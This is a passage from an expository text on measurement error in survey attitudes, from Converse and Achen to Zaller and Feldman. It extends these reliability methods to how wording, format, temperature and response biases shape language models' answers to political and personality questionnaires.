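The power and housing question shows how this could happen. Smith imagines someone who wants private power companies under a strong public regulator, and private housing with some public housing for the poor. This was a common, mildly liberal view in the mid-1950s. In 1956 this person might strongly agree with leaving both to private business, because that is basically what they want. In 1958, or even the next day, they might strongly disagree because the question leaves out the safeguards. Converse's method would classify this person as answering at random,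 even though their view had not changed.

Converse replied that the same team had written questions on other subjects that drew steady answers, and was unlikely to be incompetent only at writing policy questions. Smith's reading of the questions partly supports him. Smith found the one on isolationism vague, since it is unclear what staying home would mean for a country, but found no special fault in those on foreign aid, school aid and jobs. Answers to these were unstable too, so vagueness in the ordinary sense is probably not the whole explanation. Achen's argument doesn't depend on its being so, because his statistics treat as error anything that pulls an answer away from the person's position, including the interviewer's influence and clerical mistakes.

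### A true attitude plus error

In Achen's account, each answer has two parts. For an interview at time *t*,

x_t = τ_t + e_t

where *x* is the recorded answer, *τ* is the true attitude and *e* is the measurement error. Bartels, in *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects*, describes an attitude as the average of all the answers a person might give to a question, and the error as the variation around that average.

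Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true differences between people. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, writes it as

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If true attitudes have a variance of 2 and errors a variance of 3, the reliability is .4. If nobody's true attitude changes, answers from two interviews will also correlate at .4. But a correlation of .4 could also come from perfectly reliable questions put to people whose attitudes had changed a great deal, so two interviews aren't enough to tell which happened.

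A third interview makes it possible to tell the two apart. Call the correlation between true attitudes at the first two interviews *s*12, and at the last two *s*23. Error weakens every observed correlation by the same factor, so

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the change in attitudes:

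reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

The true stability between the first two interviews is then *r*12 divided by the reliability. This version of the calculation comes from the sociologist David Heise. Achen made slightly different assumptions about how attitudes change, but his reasoning is similar. The table applies Heise's version to four invented sets of correlations.

| r12 | r23 | r13 | Reliability | True stability over each interval |
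|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .40 | .40 | .40 | 1.00 |
| .40 | .40 | .38 | .42 | .95 |
| .40 | .40 | .30 | .53 | .75 |
| .40 | .40 | .16 | 1.00 | .40 |

The result depends on how much the correlation falls when the interval doubles. In Converse's panel it hardly fell, as in the second row, so by this calculation most of the instability is error. Erikson's estimates of true stability averaged .87 for one two-year interval and .97 for the other, or .84 over the four years. If attitudes kept changing at that rate, their correlation over 32 years would be only .25, so this still allows for a good deal of change in a lifetime.

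Erikson also considered whether the estimates were too high because people had given especially careless answers in 1958, when there was no presidential election. If so, characteristics such as age, religion and education should have predicted the 1958 answers poorly. But they predicted those answers slightly better than the answers from the other two years.

Newer surveys also contain a lot of error by this measure. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's method to 265 items in the General Social Survey, using interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was .92 for facts such as age or religion, .66 for attitudes and .49 for beliefs about race. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, found that, among 96 attitude questions, those with more response options tended to be more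 reliable.

### The effect on constraint

Because error weakens correlations between issues as well as between interviews, Achen's argument also applies to Converse's evidence on constraint. The standard correction, called the correction for attenuation, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If two questions both have a reliability of .42, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of .23 to .23/.42, or .55. Converse's average association between domestic issues was .23 for the public and .53 for candidates, so the correction could apparently close the whole gap. This is only an illustration, because Converse's measure of association was not an ordinary correlation and the candidates' answers also contained error. If the candidates' reliability were .8, their figure would rise to .66. The public would still be less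 constrained than the candidates, but the gap would be much smaller than Converse thought.

Recent data suggest this is too generous to the public. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, analysed Americans' answers to 13 policy questions in January and February 2014. They divided the variance into a part predictable from a person's views on other issues, a stable part specific to the issue, and a part that did not last from one interview to the next.

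| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| One ideological dimension | 14% |
| Stable views specific to an issue | 42% |
| Instability | 45% |

If every issue had these average shares, two issues would correlate at about .14 in absolute value. Dividing by the stable share of the variance, about .55, corrects for instability and raises the correlation to roughly .25. Among state legislators, ideology accounted for 55 percent of the variance on the issues both groups answered, without any correction. So stable opinions can still be only loosely constrained. Views on immigration and marijuana, for example, were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's other positions.

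Some of this apparent idiosyncrasy may come from using a single left–right dimension. Adding a second dimension raised the ideological share from 14 to 24 percent.

### What the calculation assumes

These corrections work only if errors are independent of one another and of the true attitude. Heise's formula also requires that the question be equally reliable each time and that the attitude at the first measurement affect the attitude at the third only through the attitude at the second.

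Errors that repeat will be mistaken for attitudes. Suppose that true attitudes account for 30 percent of the variance in answers, that a lasting habit of agreeing with statements accounts for another 12 percent, and that the rest is random. All three correlations will be .42, and the calculation will give a reliability of .42 and perfect stability, although more than a quarter of the variance attributed to attitudes is response bias.

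Achen had some evidence that respondents didn't have a general habit of agreeing with questions. A consistent liberal had to agree with one of the two civil rights questions and disagree with the other, yet this pair had one of the highest corrected correlations. That evidence can't rule out narrower repeated errors, such as a respondent misreading a question the same way at every interview.

Errors also depend on the true attitude to some extent. Somebody who strongly agrees with a statement can only err toward the middle of the scale, because there is no stronger answer. Achen tested whether this mattered by reducing the response categories to three, which should have made the problem worse, and got almost identical results.

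The opposite mistake is to count real changes as error. Someone whose opinion of welfare rises and falls with their mood may sincerely hold a different view at each interview. Since these changes don't build up over time, the formula treats them as error. Smith cites such changes as a reason to doubt that three interviews separate error from change.

Sometimes the estimates show that the assumptions have failed. Neither a reliability nor a correlation between true attitudes can exceed 1, but Smith counts 6 stability estimates above 1 out of 36 in Erikson's study, and 16 out of 32 in another. Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10 for a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, and many people presumably reversed their answers as a result, leaving almost no correlation between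 answers in the first interview and the last.

### Two publics with the same correlations

Even if every assumption about averages holds, the calculation can't show whether Achen or Converse was right. In Converse's black-and-white model, if 30 percent of people have fixed opinions, all three correlations are .3. Heise's formula then gives

reliability = .3 × .3 / .3 = .3

and a true stability of 1. A researcher who applied the formula to this public, most of it tossing coins, would conclude that attitudes were perfectly stable and the question was poor.

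This is because reliability uses the average error variance across people, which does not show how the error is distributed among them. In the earlier example of an evenly split yes-or-no question, the two publics compare as follows.

| | Error variance of each person | Average error variance | True variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converse's mixture | 0 for 30% of people, 1 for 70% | .7 | .3 | .3 |
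| Everyone leaning, 77.4% to one side | .7 for everyone | .7 | .3 | .3 |

Erikson says the dispute is about how error varies from person to person, and that "nonattitude" is technically a misnomer under these definitions. If a true attitude is the average of the answers someone might give, then even someone who answers by tossing a coin has one, exactly halfway between yes and no. Finding that everyone has a stable true attitude is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the public holds real opinions.

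Evidence about who gives unstable answers could settle the matter. If a question is vague for everybody, people who follow politics closely should give answers nearly as unstable as those of people who ignore it. The instability should instead be concentrated among the uninterested and uninformed if it comes from missing opinions.

Achen estimated each respondent's error variance and found that characteristics such as education and interest in politics predicted very little of it. Three answers give only a rough estimate of one person's error, which would weaken any observed relationship, but Achen argued that even a large upward correction would not change the conclusion. Erikson also found no relationship, and the estimated error variances were slightly higher among politically sophisticated respondents. Smith repeated the analysis on the same interviews and got essentially the same result.

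Evidence from other surveys was less clear. Smith describes telephone panels in which people gave steadier answers on issues they considered important, even though general measures such as education were poor predictors of steadiness. That would fit Converse's idea of separate issue publics. Erikson accepted that a mild version of the idea might be true if people's interest in one issue was largely unrelated to their interest in others and to their general sophistication.

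Converse also had an example that question wording could not easily explain. In a later panel, people rated politicians on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly they felt toward each. Ratings of Senator Edward Kennedy correlated at .72 over two years and .67 over four. Ratings of the less famous Senator Henry Jackson correlated at .45 and .34, though the questions differed only in the name.

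Assuming both two-year correlations were the same, Heise's formula gives a reliability of .78 for Kennedy and .58 for Jackson, with true stabilities of .93 and .77. Smith considers missing opinions of Jackson the more plausible explanation for the lower reliability. It could also arise if most people felt mildly about Jackson but strongly about Kennedy. True attitudes toward Jackson would then vary less, so the same amount of error would produce a lower reliability.

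### Averaging many questions

If error is random, asking more questions should remove it. An average of *k* questions about the same attitude keeps all the true variance but has only 1/*k* of the error variance. Its reliability is given by the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *ρ* is the reliability of one question:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten questions with a reliability of .40 give 4/4.6, or .87, and 25 give .94.

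Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used this approach in 2008 to defend Achen's conclusion. They combined many survey questions into scales for broad areas of policy, including 25 economic questions that the same people had answered in 1992 and 1996. Scores on the scales were far more stable than answers to single questions. Correlations over time differed only modestly between people with high and low political knowledge, by .15 on average. They concluded that stable policy opinions were widespread.

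The best-known reply is *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* by Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019). They divided respondents into fifths by general political knowledge and recalculated the correlations between 1992 and 1996 for scales of different lengths, drawn from the same 25 questions. The last column shows the correlation expected from the Spearman–Brown formula if all the questions measured one unchanging attitude.

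| Political knowledge | 1 question | 10 questions | 25 questions | 25 questions, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | .22 | .42 | .52 | .88 |
| Middle fifth | .38 | .65 | .70 | .94 |
| Highest fifth | .49 | .80 | .86 | .96 |

Averaging answers across questions raised the correlation for every group, but it stayed far below the expected value for the least informed fifth. With enough questions, the random error in each one should hardly matter, and the correlation should approach the stability of whatever the questions have in common. For the least informed, that common part must have been unstable. They may have changed their general outlook on economics, or may never have had much of one.

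Averaging also reduces random variation whatever its source, so the improvement can't show that the questions were at fault. Freeder and colleagues distinguish error in the question from two other sources: variation in the reasons that come to a person's mind, which is how Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain unstable answers, and guessing by people who don't know where the parties stand.

A stable average doesn't require an opinion on any particular policy, either. Imagine a public that never thinks about the policies themselves. On every economic question, half the people choose the liberal option 70 percent of the time, and the other half choose it 30 percent of the time. The answers to a single question will correlate at only .16 between interviews, but the average of 25 questions will correlate at .83. That average correctly measures a lasting general lean. Yet if an interviewer asks one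 of these people about the minimum wage twice, the two answers will match only 58 percent of the time.

Whether this is an adequate defense of the public depends on what its opinions are used for. Ansolabehere and colleagues' claim concerned broad areas of policy, and a general lean may be enough for choosing between two parties. But a general lean is much less useful to a politician who wants to know whether voters support a particular bill.

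Party identification is another difficulty for Achen's defenders. A single question about party typically produces a correlation of .75 to .85 between interviews in American election panels, about as high as a scale of 25 policy questions. Bartels estimated its reliability at .88 in the 1980 campaign. So the survey interview doesn't make every answer noisy. Achen's defenders can reply that the party question is clearer, and that everyone has heard of the Democrats and Republicans. This reply is less convincing for the studies cited by Freeder and colleagues, in which political elites gave much steadier answers than the public to identical questions. If a question is clear to politicians but unclear to voters, the error depends partly on who is answering.

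### Knowing what goes with what

Freeder and colleagues argue that earlier tests of whose opinions are unstable measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Someone can know many facts about government without knowing which side favours guaranteed jobs. Their study used American and British panels in which respondents placed the parties or candidates on the same policy scales as themselves. A respondent counted as knowing "what goes with what" on an issue only if they placed the more liberal side to the left of the other in both interviews.

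The American panel from 1972 to 1976 had four economic questions of this kind. The correlation over time was .57 for the fifth of respondents with the least general political knowledge and only .67 for the fifth with the most. But it was .36 for respondents who placed the candidates correctly on none of the four issues and .88 for those who did so on all four. Across the panels with four-question scales, the averages for these two groups were .34 and .82. The gap was smaller, at .31, in a ten-question survey whose two interviews were less than four months apart.

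Correlations could differ between the two groups even if the questions produced the same error in both. People who know the parties' positions hold more extreme views, so their true attitudes vary more. With an error variance of 1, a true variance of .5 gives a reliability of .33, and a true variance of 4.5 gives .82. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured how far people moved along the scale and whether they stayed on the same side. Those who knew the positions moved less and were more likely to stay on the same side. A wider spread of attitudes would not by itself explain why they moved less.

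They also found that the same person was 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it than when they did not. Because this compares each person with themselves, education, age and general attentiveness to the survey can't explain the difference.

On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it in the first interview also gave unstable answers. Exceptions included abortion, marijuana and school busing, on which people could hold steady views against their party. Freeder and colleagues take the general pattern as evidence that many voters follow their party and that real opinions independent of party are rare.

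Measurement error would also produce some of this pattern. Suppose every partisan who knows the party's position gives that position 80 percent of the time. Those who disagree with the party in the first interview will switch to its position 80 percent of the time in the second, while those who agree will switch away only 20 percent of the time. The two groups switch at different rates even though their underlying attitudes are the same. The finding about knowledge is therefore stronger evidence against Achen than the finding about agreement.

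Freeder and colleagues combine the two findings to estimate that 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on a typical economic issue. They treat fairly high correlations as a sign that a whole group has stable views, so the estimate isn't a count of individuals with opinions. Most of the surveys were also done before the parties moved as far apart as they are now, and the researchers expect that knowledge of party positions has since risen and made views more stable.

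### Where the dispute stands

Achen has persuaded most political scientists that the correlation between two single answers doesn't measure the stability of the opinion behind them. They agree much less on whether the remaining variation comes from the questions or from the people answering them. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) applied a statistical model that separates attitudes from error to panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. They found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, among both more and less sophisticated citizens. This is close to Achen's original conclusion and hard to reconcile with the results of Freeder and colleagues.

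Instability is concentrated among people who don't know the parties' positions, which is evidence against blaming the questions for nearly all of it. But stability rises gradually with knowledge, and even the least informed give answers that correlate over time, so the evidence doesn't support Converse's sharp division either. In Lauderdale and colleagues' data, instability over seven weeks accounted for 51 percent of the variance in answers among people with low political knowledge and still 38 percent among those with high knowledge. This instability includes question error, passing thoughts, guesses and any real changes of mind, which two interviews cannot separate.

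## Whether measurement error explains unstable model answers

Achen divided each answer into a true attitude and an error, and the error covered everything from a vague question to a clerical mistake. He could not separate these causes, because each person answered each question once per interview and always in the same words. A researcher can put a question to a language model hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, so the formula can have more terms:

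answer = lean + issue + wording + format + sampling

The lean is the model's average position across all issues. The issue term is how far its position on one issue, such as rent control, differs from that average. The wording term is the shift that comes from a particular phrasing, and the format term is the shift that comes from the order, labels or number of the options. The sampling term is the difference between one answer and the model's average answer to the same prompt. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the answers.

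*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets out a fuller version for studies that use models to label or score text. It adds terms for combinations of factors, since a wording can matter more for one issue or model than for another.

Very small changes in wording or format can change a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to models in 6 to 20 paraphrases each. The answers sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation", and models preferred the option "somewhat important" to "moderately important". To measure variation from sampling, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers to each of its short descriptions of people and situations. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than human ones, while base models'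 answers varied much more. The human variation presumably includes differences between people, so a tuned model's answers could vary less than the human ones but more than any one person's.

### What counts as error

Suppose differences between issues produce 50 percent of the variance in one model's answers, wording 15 percent, format 15 percent and sampling 20 percent. How much of this variance counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

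| Claim about the model | Terms that count as error | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| It tends to give this answer to this exact prompt | Sampling | 80% |
| It favours this policy, however someone asks | Wording, format, sampling | 50% |
| It leans left in general | Issue, wording, format, sampling | 0% |

The first claim is enough for someone who runs a voting-advice website with fixed prompts. The second is closer to what people mean by having an opinion. For the third, even the model's real positions on separate issues are a source of error, because choosing different issues would have changed the average.

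The claim also determines what to average over. Running one prompt 1,000 times removes almost all the sampling variance but leaves the 30 points of variance from wording and format. Running ten wordings in two formats, once each, leaves 15/10 + 15/2 + 20/20 = 10 points and takes 20 requests instead of 1,000.

Messing found the same problem in comparisons of chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 percent intervals contained the right value only 78 percent of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. The intervals didn't account for variation from the choice of prompt and scoring model, so more data only narrowed them around the average for one set-up.

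The amount of wording error also depends on which wordings are tested and how replies are scored. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between four wordings contributed 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving one. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the contribution to 70 percent.

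### Two obstacles to measuring reliability

The 0 percent in the table comes from applying a formula for populations to a single respondent. Reliability depends on true differences between respondents, and there are none when only one model answers. Even a person with firm opinions would have a reliability of zero if nobody else took the survey.

One solution is to compare issues instead of respondents, and measure how reliably the answers separate the policies a model supports from those it opposes. Another is to survey many models, but then the measured reliability depends on which models are in the sample. A sample of models that all lean left to a similar degree will have lower reliability than a sample from across the political spectrum, even if each model's answers are equally steady.

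The second obstacle is that the user can switch off the sampling error. For example, a model might support a policy 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, with "support" coded as +1 and "oppose" as −1.

| Temperature | True attitude (average answer) | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .84 |
| 0.5 | .69 | .52 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature removes the error but also makes the "true attitude" more extreme. This has no counterpart in Achen's model, where asking a person more carefully is supposed to reduce the error without changing the attitude. A researcher therefore has to choose which temperature defines the attitude. The developer's default is a sensible choice for claims about ordinary use.

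Messing points out a further problem with temperature zero. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, always taking the most likely next token can lock in an early step that determines everything after it. The answer at temperature zero may then not even be the most common answer at higher temperatures.

### What averaging recovers

If error is random, averages over many questions should be much steadier than single answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, when they gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, mostly about personality and emotion but including scales of right-wing authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy. The models ran at their default temperature of 1.

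Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, appeared twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5 percent of 139 usable pairs, and the two sets of answers correlated at .55. Since the prompts were identical, the obvious explanation for the other 45 percent of the variance is random sampling of the models' answers.

Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items, the averages from the two presentations correlated at .915.

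Averaging raises a correlation like this only if the items have something in common. Let *c* be the share of variance common to all the items, *s* the stable share specific to each item and *e* the random share. For *k* items,

correlation between the two averages = (c + s/k) / (c + s/k + e/k)

If the items have nothing in common, averaging them reduces the item-specific opinions as fast as the errors, and the correlation stays at .55 however many items there are. If the 35 items are as noisy as the three, *c*, the share of variance common to all items, has to be about .13 to produce a correlation of .915. The rest of the stable variance, about .42, is specific to each item.

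The result therefore supports Achen on one point, that single answers contain a lot of random error but there are also steady differences between models. It doesn't show what those differences are. The researchers apparently averaged the raw answers without reversing items worded in the opposite direction. A model's tendency to pick high or low numbers would then raise or lower its average on both occasions. A small tendency of this kind across all 35 items could produce the whole rise from .55 to .915.

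Their main analysis gives some reason to distrust the questionnaire scores. A single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the 45 scores. It partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about inner experience and how socially desirable the statements were, so questionnaires about quite different traits were partly measuring the same habits of answering.

Averaging repeated answers can produce a highly reliable score that doesn't measure the intended trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical model behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each to 25 models 30 times. The resulting scales had reliabilities of at least .93, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only .09, on average, with how people rated their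 replies. For caution the correlation was −.14, although human raters and judge models largely agreed on which models were cautious. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from the direct statements.

### Errors that do not cancel

Achen's correction assumes that errors are independent of one another. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 instruction-tuned models with an equation that drops this assumption:

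x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here *x* is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is the respondent's response bias and *ε* is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward item, such as "I worry about things", and −1 for a reverse item, such as "I keep my cool".

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent with a trait of 4 and no bias will answer 4 to the forward item and 2 to the reverse one. A respondent with an average trait of 3 who tends to answer one point too high will answer 4 to both. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire with only forward items.

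Over many items the noise averages out, leaving

average forward answer = θ + b

average reverse answer = 2m − θ + b

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias. With *r* as the correlation,

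share of variation due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the models with 20,993 people.

| | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages, five traits | +.61 to +.81 | −.69 to −.82 |
| Share of variation between respondents due to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed between +.55 and +.74 when these models were excluded. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, the models' answers also looked less coherent when a measure contained more reversed items. The average correlation between items was .61 when nearly all of them were worded in the same direction, and close to zero when half were reversed.

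The models ran at temperature zero, so sampling noise cannot explain these results. The bias was also stable within each model, especially within a single questionnaire. A correction like Achen's would therefore treat the bias as part of the true attitude, as it does with people's lasting habits of answering.

Newer and larger models also show this bias. The ten proprietary models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, had about half the average bias of the open models, but more than twice that of the average human profile.

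The shares describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If every model's true position were 2 on a five-point scale from left to right, and the models differed only in a slight tendency to pick higher numbers, bias would account for all the variation between them even though each had a clear position on the left. This did not happen in Meyer and colleagues' data, where the models clustered near the middle of the personality traits, but it could easily happen in politics, where so many models lean the same way. Their measures also cover only personality and risk, so the 81 to 90 percent can't be assumed to hold for political opinions.

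### A model that supports everything

The same confusion between trait and bias can arise on a political questionnaire. Imagine a model that answers "support" to every proposal. On a survey of 20 conservative proposals it looks like a perfect ideologue, but if ten of the proposals are liberal, it looks wholly unconstrained because it gives ten answers on each side. The next table compares it with three other invented models.

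| Model | Liberal answers to 20 conservative proposals | Liberal answers to 20 liberal proposals | Liberal answers to 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans left, no bias | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Leans left, tends to say "support" | 55% | 95% | 75% |

A balanced questionnaire gives the right lean for the last model, while either one-sided questionnaire would be off by 20 points. But it gives the same 50 percent for the model that supports everything and the one that tosses a coin. Researchers can tell these two apart by reporting support for liberal and conservative proposals separately, since the first model supports every proposal and the second supports half of each kind.

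Balancing the questions doesn't protect every measure of constraint. Suppose half the models in a sample support every proposal, the other half oppose every proposal, and their answers are scored as liberal or conservative. Two liberal proposals, or two conservative ones, will correlate at 1, and a liberal and a conservative proposal will correlate at −1. The mean absolute correlation will be 1 and the first principal component will explain all the variance, as in a population of perfect ideologues. The bias shows only in the signs of the correlations. With ten proposals of each kind, the average correlation with signs included is about −.05.

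Political questionnaires are often unbalanced. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 statements on the Political Compass where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one. On the social axis the numbers are 25 and 10, so a model would look socially conservative if it agreed with everything and socially liberal if it disagreed with everything.

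A bias towards disagreeing may be a more realistic danger than a bias towards agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models classify legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. GPT-4o chose the second label for 37 percent of the English texts, but when Braun asked whether the first label applied, it said no for 63 percent. The paper concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts fit a tendency to disagree better. When the question was "Do you disagree?", a "no" meant accepting the first label, and all five models said "no" less often than their original choices implied. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern, so researchers can't assume a direction for the bias and subtract it.

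Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, come closest to a political version of the test with reverse items. They had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite for each of 89 political statements. They argue, citing Converse, that a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no ideology to measure. To score a model, they subtract its rate of disagreement with right-wing statements from its rate of agreement with them, then subtract the same figure for left-wing statements and halve the result, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

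The instruction-tuned models still scored on the left, which is evidence that their lean is more than a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Base models scored close to zero, but balanced positions, indiscriminate agreement or random answers could each produce that score. The 11 models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

Reversing statements also does not remove a preference for socially desirable answers, because the same position is desirable whichever way the statement is worded. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared the socially desirable answers to survey questions with those of left-wing and right-wing respondents. On every item with a clear direction, the desirable answer was also more common among left-wing respondents. A model that always gives the desirable answer would therefore look liberal even on a balanced questionnaire.

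### Repeating an answer and contradicting it

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares how models answer repeated items with how they answer opposed ones. Nine models took the roles of real respondents and answered a questionnaire in which some personality items appeared twice and some had an opposite. Two answers counted as a contradiction if they fell on the same side of the midpoint for opposed statements.

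| | Same answer to a repeated item | Contradictory answers to opposed items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54% | 24% |

Random error could explain Qwen's contradictions, since Qwen changed nearly half its answers when an item was repeated. It can't explain most of Scout's. Scout's two answers to a repeated item differed 7 percent of the time, so each answer differed from its usual one about 3.5 percent of the time. If Scout answers opposed pairs as steadily as repeated items, errors at that rate would produce contradictions in at most about 7 percent of the pairs. Scout contradicted itself in 21 percent, so most of its contradictions must come from a consistent tendency in its answers.

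A response bias is the most likely explanation, though Chidichimo and colleagues note that endorsing two opposed descriptions need not be illogical, because people behave differently in different situations. The models were also role-playing other people, so the result doesn't show how Scout would answer for itself, but it does show that high stability can't rule out systematic error. Scout also passed a paraphrase test in the same benchmark, where it gave consistent answers more often than people did.

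Other evidence suggests that bias does not fully explain the models' answers. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate the same set of more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how moral each word was, and repeated every rating five times. This let them separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from its particular view of each word.

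On average, 32.1 percent of the variance came from differences between words on which the models agreed. Another 16.9 percent came from individual models' distinctive ratings of particular words, after removing each model's general bias and random noise. A model's departures from the others on one scale were easier to predict from its own departures on the remaining scales than from those of other models. This resembles constraint, although rating the word "tax" is very different from holding a view on taxation.

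### A design that could separate the explanations

A political study could use the same plan, in which every model answers every version of every question. It might cover 40 issues, each worded as a proposal and as its opposite. For example, the opposite of raising the minimum wage should be leaving it unchanged, not cutting it, because a moderate model could sensibly reject both a raise and a cut and would then look like a model that opposes everything.

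Each proposal would need five vague wordings and five detailed ones. The vague wordings could refer to raising the minimum wage, while the detailed ones would all describe the same policy, such as a federal minimum of $15 within three years. Asking each question with the options in both orders, five times per order at the default temperature, would require 40 × 2 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 8,000 answers per model.

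For each issue, half the difference between support for the proposal and support for its opposite measures the model's position. The average of the two levels of support, minus 50 percent, measures its tendency to say "support". The three explanations then predict different results.

| | Real opinion, vague question | No opinion | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for the proposal | Clearly above or below half | About half | Clearly above or below half |
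| Average support for its opposite | On the other side of half | About half | On the same side of half |
| Disagreement between wordings when the question gives details | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A model with a moderate position could also split its answers evenly, so the study would have to vary the size of some proposals, as in the minimum-wage test for centrists.

Testing several models on identical questions would help to show how much of the instability comes from the questions and how much from the models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o kept nearly all its answers under rewordings that changed many of Llama 3.2 1B's, so the rewordings alone cannot explain the changes. A more capable model may be better at working out what a vague question means, much as an informed voter is.

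Two additions would deal with biases from the answer format. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on only half the items, but nobody has tested this yet. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects free-text answers alongside its agree-or-disagree scale, because a model can't just agree when there is no statement to agree with.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* recommends socially sensitive questions that hardly divide left from right as a cleaner test of whether a model prefers respectable answers. If a model gives the respectable answer as reliably on these questions as on ones that sharply divide left from right, social desirability could explain much of its apparent liberalism, whereas a political lean is the better explanation if it does so only on the divisive questions.

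## Answers assembled from what comes to mind

Converse and Achen disagreed about how many people have real political opinions, but both assumed that anyone with an opinion has a single fixed one. Zaller and Feldman (1992) dropped this assumption in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argued that most people hold reasons both for and against a policy, called considerations, and answer a survey question using whichever ones come to mind.

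One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more on services because education was in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. Converse's black-and-white model would class the teacher as having no opinion. Achen's model would place the teacher's true attitude somewhere between the two answers and attribute the difference to error. Zaller and Feldman treat both answers as sincere and do not think a truer attitude lies behind them.

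### The theory

The theory has three axioms. The first is that most people have opposing considerations on most issues. The second is that they answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The third is that chance partly determines which considerations are salient, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to be.

Suppose that 80 percent of a person's considerations on an issue favour the liberal side, that each comes to mind independently, and that the person gives the answer favoured by most of those that come to mind.

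| Considerations that come to mind | Liberal answers | Same answer in two interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |

People who follow politics should therefore give steadier answers, since they have more considerations in mind. Achen found almost no such difference, but Zaller and Feldman cite later studies that measured political knowledge with factual tests and did find one.

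Everyone in a public like this has a leaning, so correlations over time cannot favour the theory over Achen's. The two accounts differ more clearly about what changes an answer. Achen's errors are independent of everything else, whereas Zaller and Feldman expect any reminder of a reason to push people's answers in a predictable direction. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37 percent of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent of those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made them think about fairness.

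The accounts also disagree about whether to correct for measurement error. Zaller (2012) objects in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the usual corrections remove people's ambivalence along with the error caused by flawed questions. After correction, a citizen who is torn over the size of government can look as coherent as a committed activist.

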